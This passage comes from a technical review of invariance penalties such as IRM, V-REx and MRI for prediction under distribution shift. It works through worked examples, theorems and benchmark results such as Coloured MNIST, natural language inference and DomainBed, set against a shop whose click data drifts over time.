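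Short windows avoid this mixing but contain fewer examples. If the noise variance is 1 and each window holds 25 examples, the estimated coefficient of $s$ has a standard error of about 0.2. That is as large as the fall in $a$ from one period to the next, so a stable feature can look as changeable as an unstable one. With 2,500 examples, the standard error is about 0.02. Shorter windows may also add no variety, since Yao and colleagues note that the distribution need not change between consecutive timestamps.

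### What happens in the next period

Even when exact IRM correctly identifies $v$ as unstable, dropping it may be a mistake. The excess loss of each predictor in the next period is the squared difference between the new $a$ and the predictor's weight on $v$:

| Next value of $a$ | Pooled ERM (weight 0.7) | Last period only (weight 0.5) | Exact IRM (weight 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
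| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| −0.5 | 1.44 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

If $a$ recovers slightly to 0.6, dropping $v$ is by far the worst choice. If $a$ continues its steady fall to 0.3, last-period training does best. IRM does best only if $a$ reverses to −0.5, in which case ERM's excess loss is higher than the 1.25 of a constant prediction.

A simple rule determines when dropping $v$ is better than giving it a positive weight $c$:

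$$a^2 < (a-c)^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 2ac < c^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a < \frac{c}{2}$$

Last-period training sets $c$ to the last value of $a$, so dropping $v$ beats it only if the next $a$ is less than half the last one. Here the next $a$ would have to be below 0.25, which is a larger fall than in either of the previous steps. Dropping $v$ beats pooled ERM if the next $a$ is below 0.35. At $a = 0.3$, an experiment that compared IRM only with pooled ERM would therefore count as a success for invariance, although training on the latest data would have done better.

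If $a$ kept falling by 0.2, to 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.3, a model retrained after each period would have an excess loss of 0.04 in every period. A model that ignored $v$ would have excess losses of 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09. Ignoring $v$ is therefore better only in the middle two periods, when $a$ is close to zero.

The rule also holds on average when the next coefficient is partly random. Suppose it equals $\rho$ times the last one, plus an unpredictable change $u$ with mean 0. The expected excess losses are then

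$$\text{dropping } v:\; \rho^2 a^2 + \mathrm{Var}(u), \qquad \text{last period only}:\; (1-\rho)^2 a^2 + \mathrm{Var}(u)$$

where $a$ is the last coefficient. Dropping $v$ wins if $\rho$ is below one half, meaning that less than half of the relation typically survives into the next period. If the coefficient is equally likely to rise or fall from its present value, $\rho$ is 1 and last-period training wins, however large the random changes are. The best weight in general is $\rho a$, which shrinks the last coefficient without necessarily discarding it.

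A moderate penalty can produce such shrinkage. With $\lambda = 10$, IRMv1 gives $v$ a weight of about 0.34 and $s$ a weight of about 1.11. If $a$ then becomes 0.3, the excess loss is 0.01, lower than for any of the three predictors in the table. This is partly luck, because the penalty does not depend on the order of the periods. If $a$ had instead risen from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 1.1, the weights would have been the same, but the excess loss would have been 0.59, compared with 0.04 for last-period training.

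The case for dropping $v$ is stronger when the goal is to protect against the worst outcome. Arjovsky and colleagues want a low loss in every possible environment, including hypothetical ones in which someone switches off the Sun. Lazzaretto and colleagues prove that, without recent data and with no limit on how the unstable coefficients may change, the invariant part alone is the best predictor in the worst case. In the example, the invariant part always explains 1 unit of the variance in $y$, whereas the last-period predictor does worse than a constant if $a$ falls below −0.75. Next-period evaluation instead measures the loss in the environment that actually follows, which in a gradually changing stream usually resembles the last one.

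### Why V-REx keeps the unstable feature

V-REx does not drop $v$ in this example, however strong the penalty. The losses with and without $v$, leaving out the constant noise variance, are as follows:

| Weight on $v$ | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.0526 |

Dropping $v$ raises the average loss and makes the losses much less equal. For any weight $c$, the variance of the losses is $0.107(0.7-c)^2 + 0.0004$, so the variance and the average loss are both lowest at $c = 0.7$. V-REx therefore returns the ERM predictor at every value of $\beta$. This exact match depends on the even spacing of the coefficients, but uneven spacing can make little difference. With coefficients of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the weight falls only from 0.7 to 0.64 as $\beta$ grows without limit.

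*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* proves that equal losses can identify the causes of a label if, among other conditions, the label is equally noisy throughout. In the example, the noise term $\varepsilon$ has constant variance, but a predictor that leaves out $v$ also treats $av$ as noise, and the variance of $av$ falls from 0.81 to 0.25. The equal-noise condition must therefore apply to everything that the invariant predictor leaves out, and a relation that changes in strength is enough to violate it.

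V-REx can discard a relation that changes sign but not strength. If $a$ had been 0.5 in two periods and −0.5 in the third, ERM would give $v$ a weight of 0.17. Without $v$, the loss would be the same in all three periods, so a large $\beta$ would push the weight towards zero.

In the original example, ICP rejects $s$ alone because the residual variance changes, and rejects $s$ and $v$ together because the coefficient of $v$ changes. It also rejects every other subset, so it selects nothing. Pfister and colleagues expect this result whenever something alters the label's own mechanism. IRM can still select $s$ because the expected label given $s$ is the same in every period.

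### Discarding or tracking a changing relation

A model can keep what is stable and still update what changes. Lazzaretto and colleagues estimate the constant part of the coefficients from the whole history, then estimate the changing part from a short recent window and add the two. In the example, their method learns the weight of $s$ from all three periods and the weight of $v$ from the last one. With unlimited data, it gives the same result as training on the last period alone. With little recent data, it is more accurate because it estimates fewer coefficients from the recent window.

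In one of their simulations, seven of ten dimensions were stable, the history had 6,000 observations and each recent window had 30. Estimating all ten coefficients from the window gives an error of about 10/30 of the noise variance, or 0.33. The combined method estimates the seven stable coefficients from the history and only the other three from the window, which reduces the error to roughly 7/6,000 + 3/30, or 0.10. In the simulation, it explained more variance than regression on the recent window alone. This advantage came from using old data to estimate the stable part, although the simulation did favour invariance because the unstable coefficients moved outside their historical range. The method assumes that the unstable coefficients are roughly constant within the recent window.

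Other papers also avoid discarding every factor that changes. *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* (2025) learns static and dynamic causes separately and uses both. *Beyond Invariance* (2026) measures how each factor shifts and whether the shift affects the prediction, then selects which factors to suppress.

The split between stable and changing parts can itself be ambiguous. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation*, prove that when a recommender has to infer its environments from interaction logs, different splits can fit the data equally well, however much data there is. The linear example has a simple version of this problem, because

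$$s + a\,v = (s + v) + (a-1)\,v$$

Treating $s + v$ as the stable part and dropping the remainder would put a weight of 1 on $v$. IRM rejects this choice when the time windows are known, because a regression on $s + v$ alone has coefficients of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 in the three periods. If the windows mix the regimes, the differences between these coefficients can disappear.

Whether to track a relation also depends on why it changed. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes target drift, in which the label's mechanism changes, from confounder drift, in which a common cause changes and only the observed association moves. In its medical example, severely ill patients are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases changes, so does the association between treatment and recovery, even though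 the treatment works as before.

In the shop, customers might grow tired of discounts and respond to them less. That would be target drift, and the model would need to learn the new response. Alternatively, the sales count might lose its predictive value because the discount behind it has ended. Recording the discount as a feature would then help more than dropping the count or repeatedly re-estimating its weight. Barboza and colleagues note that if nobody records the discount, the data alone cannot show that its effect has stayed the same.

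## What does theory say the penalties need in order to work?

In the linear example, exact IRM could separate the stable feature from the drifting one because there were only two features, unlimited data and three clearly different periods. A click model may have thousands of features and a limited sample from each day, and the days may closely resemble each other. Several theorems show how much harder the task becomes under these conditions.

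### The number of environments

Rosenfeld and colleagues study a model in which the label $y$ is either +1 or −1, with the same frequencies in every environment. The label generates two groups of features. The stable features have mean $y\mu_c$ and the same noise in every environment. The $d_e$ spurious features have mean $y\mu_e$, and their mean and noise can both differ between environments. The learner sees only a mixture of these features. It has unlimited data from each environment, so no failure can be due to sampling noise.

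Suppose the mixture and the representation are both linear. If the number of environments $E$ is greater than $d_e$, exact IRM finds the best predictor that uses only stable features, except in degenerate cases. If $E$ is $d_e$ or less and the environments' means are linearly independent, the best IRM solution also uses spurious features.

The reason is that changes in several spurious features can cancel out. Suppose the shop has two temporary signals, the weekly sales count and the number of recent reviews. Both have noise with variance 1, and the means for non-buyers are the negatives of those for buyers:

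| Environment | Sales count, mean for buyers | Reviews, mean for buyers | Best weight on their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

For a feature with means $\pm m$ and variance $s^2$, the best weight in a logistic classifier is $2m/s^2$. In the first two environments the sum of the signals has means $\pm 1.5$ and variance 2, so its best weight is 1.5 in both. The sum therefore satisfies IRM's invariance condition, although both of its parts have changed. IRM also selects a predictor that includes the sum, because the extra information lowers the loss. Adding the third environment rules out the sum, because its best weight there is different, and no other combination of the two signals has the same best weight in all three.

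Each further environment removes one such combination. When $E$ is $d_e$ or less, the solution can retain $d_e + 1 - E$ dimensions of spurious information. With 100 spurious features and seven daily environments, it can retain 94. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor built only from spurious features can satisfy IRM's constraint, and that it makes fewer errors than the best stable predictor in environments where the spurious combination separates the labels more clearly.

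A month of daily data provides at most 30 environments, and ten years of annual data provide ten. The number of useful environments may be smaller, because a day with the same distribution as the day before adds no constraint.

### Non-linear models

More environments may not solve the problem if the model is non-linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing a predictor that looks invariant in training but is not. For each label in each training environment, they draw a ball around the mean of the spurious features, making the balls large enough that together they contain nearly all the training examples. The predictor uses only stable features inside the balls but uses every feature outside them, as ERM would.

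The predictor's behaviour outside the balls barely affects the IRM penalty because so few training examples are there. Suppose there are 1,000 spurious features and each ball's radius is 22% larger than an example's typical distance from the mean. The theorem's formula then implies that at most about one training example in 37 trillion is outside the balls. But if a later environment is far enough from all the training environments, nearly all of its examples are outside, and the predictor behaves like an ERM predictor. If the spurious relations also reverse strongly enough, more than 97% of its predictions can be wrong. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend these results to V-REx and RVP.

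The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training would find it. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, also object that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap. Tomorrow's clicks usually overlap heavily with those of recent days, so most would fall inside the balls, where the predictor uses stable features. However, as Rosenfeld and colleagues point out, ERM also does reasonably well when the new environment resembles the old ones. A shop would want the penalty mainly as protection against an abrupt change, but the theorem shows that a low penalty does not guarantee this protection for non-linear models.

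### How IRMv1 can increase reliance on a spurious feature

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, which affects IRMv1 but not exact IRM. They simplified the coloured-digit benchmark to two bits, the digit's shape $x_1$ and its colour $x_2$. These and the label $y$ are each +1 or −1. In their example, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. Shape and colour are independent given the label.

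Consider predictors of the form $f = b x_1 + c x_2$, and let $r_e$ be the average of $x_2 y$, which is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. With squared loss, the IRMv1 derivative is zero when the averages of $f^2$ and $fy$ are equal:

$$b^2 + c^2 + 1.6\,b\,c\,r_e = 0.8\,b + c\,r_e$$

For this to hold at two different values of $r_e$, the terms with and without $r_e$ must balance separately:

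$$b^2 + c^2 = 0.8\,b, \qquad 1.6\,b\,c = c$$

If $c = 0$, then $b$ is 0.8 or 0. Exact IRM selects the predictor with $b = 0.8$. But the equations also hold when $b = 0.625$ and $c$ is about 0.33 or −0.33. The predictor with $c = 0.33$ has the lowest training loss of the four, so IRMv1 selects it when the penalty weight is very large. ERM gives colour a weight of only 0.25, so the penalty increases the model's reliance on colour.

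The following table gives the losses, defined as half the squared error. In the test environment, colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time.

| Predictor | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, very large $\lambda$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Adding environments does not remove the extra solutions, because every new value of $r_e$ leads to the same two equations. IRMv1 still chooses the solution with $c = 0.33$ as long as colour agrees with the label more than about 72% of the time on average. The extra solutions exist only if the stable feature is strong, meaning that shape agrees with the label more than about 85% of the time (or less than 15%). In the original benchmark, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time, and IRMv1 at its theoretical optimum selects shape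 alone.

Adjacent days are likely to produce the conditions for this failure. If a promotion runs for two weeks, its signal may predict purchases well on all 14 days. The signal's average strength then stays high, and adding days from the same promotion does not help IRMv1 reject the signal.

### The reciprocal objective

Huh and Baidya trace the failure to the average of $f^2$ in IRMv1's condition. That average can differ between environments, so satisfying the condition in every environment does not make any quantity equal across them.

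They propose a "reciprocal twin" of IRM, which they call MRI. Instead of the expected label given the model's output, MRI requires the expected output given the label to be the same in all environments. Its practical version, MRI-v1, compares the environments directly:

$$\mathbb{E}_e[f y] = \mathbb{E}_{e'}[f y] \quad \text{for every pair of environments } e, e'$$

In the two-bit example, $0.8b + c r_e$ must therefore be the same at $r_e = 0.6$ and $r_e = 0.5$, so $c = 0$. Minimising the ordinary loss then gives $b = 0.8$.

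With more features, each environment contributes a linear equation in the weights of the spurious features. Huh and Baidya prove that a linear MRI-v1 predictor drops all $d_s$ spurious features if there are more than $d_s$ environments and their averages of feature times label are in general position, meaning that no environment's equation is redundant. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same threshold for exact IRM, but Huh and Baidya's proof does not assume Gaussian features or binary labels. The linear problem is also convex, so gradient descent reaches the same solution from any starting point. IRMv1, by contrast, usually ended at a wrong solution in Huh and Baidya's small linear example.

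In return, MRI makes stronger assumptions. The frequencies of the labels and the distribution of the stable features must not change between environments. Suppose purchases are coded as 1 and non-purchases as 0, and a sale triples the shop's purchase rate. Even if the model's average output for buyers stays the same, the average of $fy$ triples, so MRI-v1 would penalise the predictor.

Two ordinary days in the same week come closer to meeting these assumptions than an ordinary day and a sale day. But their spurious relations also differ less, so the equations that should rule out spurious features are nearly identical.

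### When ERM does as well

The benefit of a penalty also depends on the kind of shift. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, calculate how many examples are enough for ERM and for a version of IRMv1 that allows a small violation of the constraint.

Under covariate shift, both methods converge on the same predictor. The expected label given all the features is the same in every environment, so the predictor that is best on the pooled data is also best in each environment separately. This assumes that the model class contains the correct predictor. To come within $\nu$ of the lowest possible loss, with a failure probability of at most $\delta$, it is enough for ERM to have more examples than

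$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

where $L$ is the largest possible loss and $|\mathcal{H}|$ is the number of candidate models. For a large class of models, the formula for IRM has a 4 in place of the 2. With a million candidates and a failure probability of 5%, this raises the number of examples by about 4%.

When a feature is an effect of the label or shares an unobserved cause with it, ERM keeps using that feature however much data is available. For linear models in these cases, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM comes within a distance $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the desired weights with a number of examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the distance therefore multiplies the number of examples in the guarantee by 16.

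The guarantee also requires the environments to be varied enough. For any candidate error in the model's weights, each environment defines a vector that depends on its feature correlations. These vectors must cover every direction by a fixed margin. For a polynomial model of degree $p$ with $n$ input dimensions, the required number of environments grows as $n^p$. A quadratic model with ten inputs would therefore need on the order of 100 environments.

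If Tuesday differs from Monday only in which customers visit and which products they view, a penalty would improve little on ERM with a suitable model. If an unobserved discount creates a spurious relation, IRM could in principle do better than ERM. However, adjacent days with similar discounts define nearly parallel vectors, so they may not meet the condition for the guarantee.

### From past environments to new ones

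A predictor that is invariant across all past environments may not remain so. Kamath and colleagues consider distributions that depend on a parameter $\theta$, such as the size of a discount. They prove that a relation can hold throughout a quarter of $\theta$'s range and fail outside it, even if the distributions change continuously with $\theta$.

They obtain a better result when the probabilities are analytic functions of $\theta$, such as polynomials. An analytic function's values on any small interval determine the whole function, so if a relation varies anywhere in the range, the set of points at which it matches a given value is negligibly small. When the inputs and labels have finitely many possible values, almost any two different environments are enough for exact IRM to identify what is invariant over the whole range. The corresponding result for IRMv1's constraint requires a continuum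 of environments.

So two adjacent days could be enough in principle, if the same formula keeps describing the data and the shop knows both distributions exactly. If a new competitor or a redesigned website changes the formula, the shop cannot tell from past days what will remain stable.

There may also be more than one invariant predictor. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, each of two features has a stable relation to the label on its own, but their joint relation to it changes between environments. A predictor based on the first feature always has a loss of 0.47. One based on the second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$, because $\theta$ changes how often that feature is informative. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, as it could easily be over a run of similar days, IRM selects the second feature. If $\theta$ later approaches its upper limit of one third,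 the loss rises to about 0.50, no better than always predicting zero.

### Small differences and limited data

In real samples, even a truly stable relation looks slightly different in each environment. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three two-bit environments. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in all three, while colour agrees 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. With these exact values, IRMv1's constraints lead to the correct predictor. When the researchers changed the agreement rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling noise, the solution became the predictor that always outputs zero.

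Estimating a rate of 75% from about 7,500 examples typically gives an error of half a percentage point. A finite penalty weight tolerates some of this noise. In the same example, at small weights, IRMv1 gave similar results with exact and noisy values, but as the weight increased, it switched abruptly to zero on the noisy data. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the weight may need to grow with the amount of data.

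Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how distinct the environments are with a separation parameter $\gamma$. When the shifts come from the label, the number of samples at which learning starts to succeed is proportional to

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the data, $k$ is the number of invariant dimensions and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. If two adjacent days are separated by a tenth as much as an ordinary day and a sale day, they need 100 times as many samples. Even with ten times as many environments, the formula still gives a tenfold increase.

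Even with enough data, the problem may take too much computation to solve. Zhou and colleagues construct cases with a single invariant dimension that an exhaustive search can find from a moderate number of samples. If a related problem in sparse recovery is as hard as they assume, no algorithm can reliably find that dimension in polynomial time. Because the cases are specially constructed, the result does not show that the problem is equally hard on ordinary click data.

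Cutting a fixed history into shorter windows creates more environments but leaves less data in each. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) proves that V-REx can fail to identify the invariant feature when the number of environments exceeds the order of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the total number of examples. With a million examples, this is on the order of 1,000 environments with 1,000 examples each. If every example has its own timestamp and counts as a separate environment, V-REx can fail with a probability of one quarter, even when the total sample is very large.

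Merging neighbouring timestamps reduces the noise, but it also leaves fewer environments for ruling out spurious features. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) reaches a similar condition for a different method of selecting invariant features. If each environment has limited data, the correct set of features must minimise the sum of the real discrepancies between environments and the estimation bias within them, even with unlimited environments. When adjacent days barely differ, the estimation bias can determine which set has the lowest sum.

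*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, notes that a spurious feature can look invariant if the relevant factor does not vary at all. More data from a single promotion will only make the estimate of the promotional relation more accurate.

### When environments differ greatly

Large differences between environments make invariant relations easier to identify, but they can also remove the need for a penalty. Zheng and Teng (2026) argue in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* that this is why ERM sometimes matches or beats methods designed for distribution shift.

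They start with the familiar case of one feature that causes the label and one that is its effect:

$$y = \gamma z_1 + \varepsilon_1, \qquad z_2 = y + \varepsilon_2$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the causal relation, not the separation parameter in the previous formula. If the noise terms $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent and have variances $b$ and $c$, the regression weights are

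$$z_1:\; \gamma\,\frac{c}{b+c}, \qquad z_2:\; \frac{b}{b+c}$$

As $c$ grows, $z_2$ becomes a noisier measure of the label, so ERM relies on it less. Zheng and Teng keep $b$ at 1 and compare three environments, where $c$ is 1, 2 and 3, with 30 environments, where $c$ runs from 1 to 30. In a pooled regression with equal amounts of data from each environment, the average of $c$ determines the weights. Going from three environments to 30 raises that average from 2 to 15.5 and lowers the weight on $z_2$ from 0.33 to 0.06.

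In this example, ERM gives the spurious feature $z_2$ a low weight because the feature is weak on average. The weight would still be 0.06 if $c$ were 15.5 in every environment, with no shift, so the example does not show that the shift itself helps.

The same explanation fits their experiment with coloured digits. When colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, ERM was 28% accurate on test images with mostly reversed colours. When colour agreed with the label only 50% of the time in the second environment, accuracy rose to 50%. This change lowered colour's average agreement with the label from 85% to 70%, below shape's 75%.

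Zheng and Teng also offer a general theorem. They assume that the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most $\alpha$ for every pair of environments. They then bound the share of environments in which a predictor is wrong by more than a small amount:

$$1 - \frac{\alpha + \log 2}{\log(E-1)} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2E}}$$

The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for values of $\alpha$ up to $\log((E-1)/2)$. The bound falls as $\alpha$ rises, and they conclude that larger shifts improve learning.

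This conclusion does not follow, because $\alpha$ is only an upper limit on the shift, so nearly identical environments also satisfy the assumption when $\alpha$ is large. With 1,001 such environments and $\alpha$ set to its highest permitted value, the theorem would imply with 95% confidence that any predictor, even a constant one, is accurate in at least 96% of them, so the theorem cannot be correct as stated.

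The examples still suggest that, without a penalty, ERM will drop a temporary signal only if the history includes enough periods in which the signal was weak or reversed. Several adjacent days within one promotion don't include such periods. A history of several years might, if it contains many promotions and many ordinary weeks.

### Partial invariance

So far the aim has been to remove every relation that changes. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*, argue that this is too strict when the effect of a real cause changes over time. In their example,

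$$y = x_1 + c_e x_2 + \varepsilon, \qquad x_3 = y + \text{noise}$$

where $c_e$ is +1 in some environments and −1 in others. Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ cause the label, and $x_3$ is an effect of it. IRM keeps only $x_1$. It correctly removes $x_3$, but it also discards $x_2$, which explains as much of the label's variance as $x_1$ does.

Choraria and colleagues suggest applying the penalty only within a group of similar environments. If $c_e$ is +1 throughout the group, IRM can keep both causes and still remove $x_3$. In their "partitioning" version, the model trains only on the selected group. In "conditioning", it minimises the ordinary loss on all the data but applies the penalty only within the group. For data that change over time, they recommend a group from the recent past, which they assume will resemble the near future.

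They prove that this can work when the shop knows roughly how many feature weights differ between each environment and a reference day. Suppose there are 20 causal features, the selected days differ from the reference day in at most two weights, and the other changing features have more than twice as many possible weights as the feature of interest. If a group of five days also includes one on which only the desired features affect the label, IRM recovers those features with a probability of at least 75%. For ten days, the guarantee falls to 56%, because each extra day could add an unwanted difference.

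A second theorem covers data that also contain spurious features, and it requires many varied environments within the group. Choraria and colleagues acknowledge that the number needed in the worst case is infeasible, but they expect two environments to be enough in some practical cases.

Adjacent days tend to be similar, so using them as environments helps the model keep causes whose effects change slowly, but it also makes temporary spurious relations look stable. With a two-week window within one promotion, IRM might preserve the current effect of price but fail to exclude the sales count.

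Choraria and colleagues also note that ERM would probably outperform both IRM and partial invariance in their simplest setting, where every feature causes the label. The argument for a penalty depends on there being features such as $x_3$, which predict the label without causing it. The relation between these features and the label must also vary enough within the selected period for the penalty to detect it.

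## When do the penalties help in controlled tests?

In theory, an invariance penalty can remove a spurious feature only if the feature's relation to the label differs enough between environments. Researchers can test this by building datasets in which they control this difference. They have also tried the penalties on existing images, texts and shopping records, where an environment is a style of picture or a kind of user behaviour, not a period of time.

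### Coloured MNIST

The standard test is Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell digits 0–4 (label 0) from digits 5–9 (label 1). They first flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a model that recognises every digit by its shape is right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image to match its label after the flips, red for 1 and green for 0, and switched the colour of 20% of the images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. A model that uses only colour is therefore right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% in the test environment.

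*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* adds results for V-REx, MM-REx and GroupDRO with the same training settings and notes that some numbers in its table came from tuning on the test set.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| GroupDRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
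| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

IRMv1's accuracy is 16.6 points lower than ERM's in training and 49.8 points higher in the test. GroupDRO fails because it minimises the loss only on the worse of the two training environments, and even there colour predicts the label better than shape does.

### How much the environments must differ

In *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Choe, Ham and Park (2020) kept the average switching rate in training at 20% and widened the gap between the two environments' rates. With a gap of five percentage points (22.5% and 17.5%), IRMv1 already did better than guessing on the test images. Its accuracy rose as the gap widened and came close to the 70.6% of a model trained on grey images.

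They also made the stable relation slightly unstable by flipping more labels in one training environment than in the other. IRMv1 still reached 70.4% accuracy when the flip rates differed by five percentage points. Accuracy fell to about 50% when they differed by ten points, the same as the difference in colour switching. At larger differences, it approached ERM's accuracy because colour had become the steadier feature. Similarly, if the effect of price drifted as much as that of a promotional signal, IRMv1 would not favour price.

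In a text version of the test, the misleading feature was punctuation. Choe and colleagues ended most positive sentences with a full stop and most negative ones with an exclamation mark, then reversed the pattern in the test data. There, a simple model based on averaged word vectors was right 61.4% of the time when trained with IRMv1 and 30.4% when trained with ERM. On new sentences punctuated as in the two training environments, however, ERM scored 71.2% and 81.8%, against 57.7% and 62.1% for IRMv1.

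Krueger and colleagues made Coloured MNIST harder by also changing the mix of classes, digits or shades of colour between the training environments. V-REx beat IRM in all three versions but needed careful tuning. The researchers tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance. At some of the stronger imbalances, no IRM combination beat guessing, and only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the V-REx combinations did in the three versions, respectively.

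### Test environments and batch size

A single reversed test environment can give a misleading ranking of methods. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues tested models on 19 versions of Coloured MNIST, with switching rates from 5% to 95%. At the usual rate of 90%, the best of three methods was IRM-Game, which trains a separate classifier for each environment and averages them, followed by Fishr and then IRMv1. Below 40%, the order was reversed.

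Across all 19 environments, ERM averaged 49.2%, with a gap of 90.7 points between its best and worst results. IRMv1 averaged 67.1%, with a gap of 3.4 points. These averages give equal weight to a complete reversal and no change. The accuracy of a fixed model changes linearly with the switching rate, so these figures imply that ERM does better whenever colour matches the label more than about 68% of the time. Both training environments are well inside that range, so ERM would also do better in a new environment similar to them.

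The training procedure also matters. When Zhang, Sharma and colleagues switched from using all 50,000 training images per step to batches of 1,024, all seven invariance methods improved, and the gap between the best and worst average accuracy shrank from 2.5 points to 1.1. IRMv0 improved most, from 65.4% to 68.4%. Batch size therefore explained some of the apparent differences between methods. Three techniques designed for large batches also helped, but less. The best of them, sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss, raised the seven-method average by 0.6 points, compared with 1.4 for small batches.

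Nearly all the methods lost accuracy when the network's hidden layers had more than the usual 390 units. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) likewise concludes that IRMv1 is prone to overfitting and does not reliably achieve invariance.

### From artificial to natural biases

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues also compared the methods on more realistic images. The table shows average accuracy across test environments:

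| Dataset | Stable feature | Misleading feature | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured Object | Object | Colour | 41.1 | 64.4 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | Object in a photograph | Handwritten digit | 40.4 | 61.5 | 62.3 |
| CelebA | Smile | Hair colour | 72.4 | 72.5 | 72.3 |
| VLCS | Object | Surroundings | 63.2 | 62.7 | 63.2 |
| PACS | Object | Texture | 70.0 | 68.9 | 69.4 |

The penalties added more than 20 points on the first two datasets, where the researchers attached an artificial feature to each image. They added almost nothing on CelebA, a set of portraits, even though the researchers controlled how strongly hair colour was associated with smiling.

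Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, found a similar decline in natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In a toy version with one-letter premises, IRM was right on all the test examples and ERM on none.

The next experiment used real sentences and BERT, a pretrained language model. An artificial marker placed before each hypothesis matched the label in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other.

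| Test examples where the marker matches the label | ERM | IRM | Trained without markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93.5 | 92.3 | 90.0 |
| 33% | 85.2 | 87.2 | 89.3 |
| None | 79.2 | 83.5 | 88.9 |

IRM reduced the model's reliance on the marker but did not eliminate it, and its largest advantage over ERM was 4.3 points.

The final experiments used biases already present in the data. For instance, a hypothesis with a negation word is often a contradiction, so a model can guess the label without reading the premise. Dranker and colleagues built the environments by training a second model on the hypotheses alone and sorting the examples by whether its guesses were right. They then mixed the examples so that those guesses were right 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. This method requires knowing the bias in advance.

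IRM scored higher than ERM where the hint was wrong (65.1% against 62.6%) and lower where it was right (91.4% against 97.4%). If every example contained a hint, IRM would score higher overall only when more than about 71% of the hints were wrong, compared with an average of 20% in training.

The second bias tested was word overlap between the two sentences. For this bias, IRM's advantage on misleading examples was 1.5 points, smaller than the variation between random seeds. IRM matched ERM on one outside benchmark and did worse on the other.

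Dranker and colleagues then varied three factors separately, testing on examples where the bias was misleading:

- **Bias prevalence**, the share of training examples that contain the biased feature. IRM improved as prevalence rose, probably because more examples showed the penalty that the feature was unstable.
- **Bias strength**, how often the feature matches the label. Both methods did worse on the natural biases as strength rose, but ERM's accuracy fell faster.
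- **Dataset size.** With less data, ERM did better than IRM on both natural biases. For word overlap, IRM was ahead only with the largest training set.

The researchers ran each setting with five random seeds. In the experiments with natural biases and reduced training sets, some IRM runs performed little better than chance. The reduced sets still had roughly 90,000 to 150,000 examples in the tests of prevalence and strength. These failures were easy to detect because training accuracy was also low, but the researchers had no reliable way to choose a penalty weight that prevented them.

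### DomainBed

Published results were hard to compare because researchers used different networks and tuning methods. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) addressed this with DomainBed, a shared set of tests covering seven image datasets. One dataset, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. DomainBed trains a model on all but one of a dataset's environments, such as these four styles, and tests it on the one left out.

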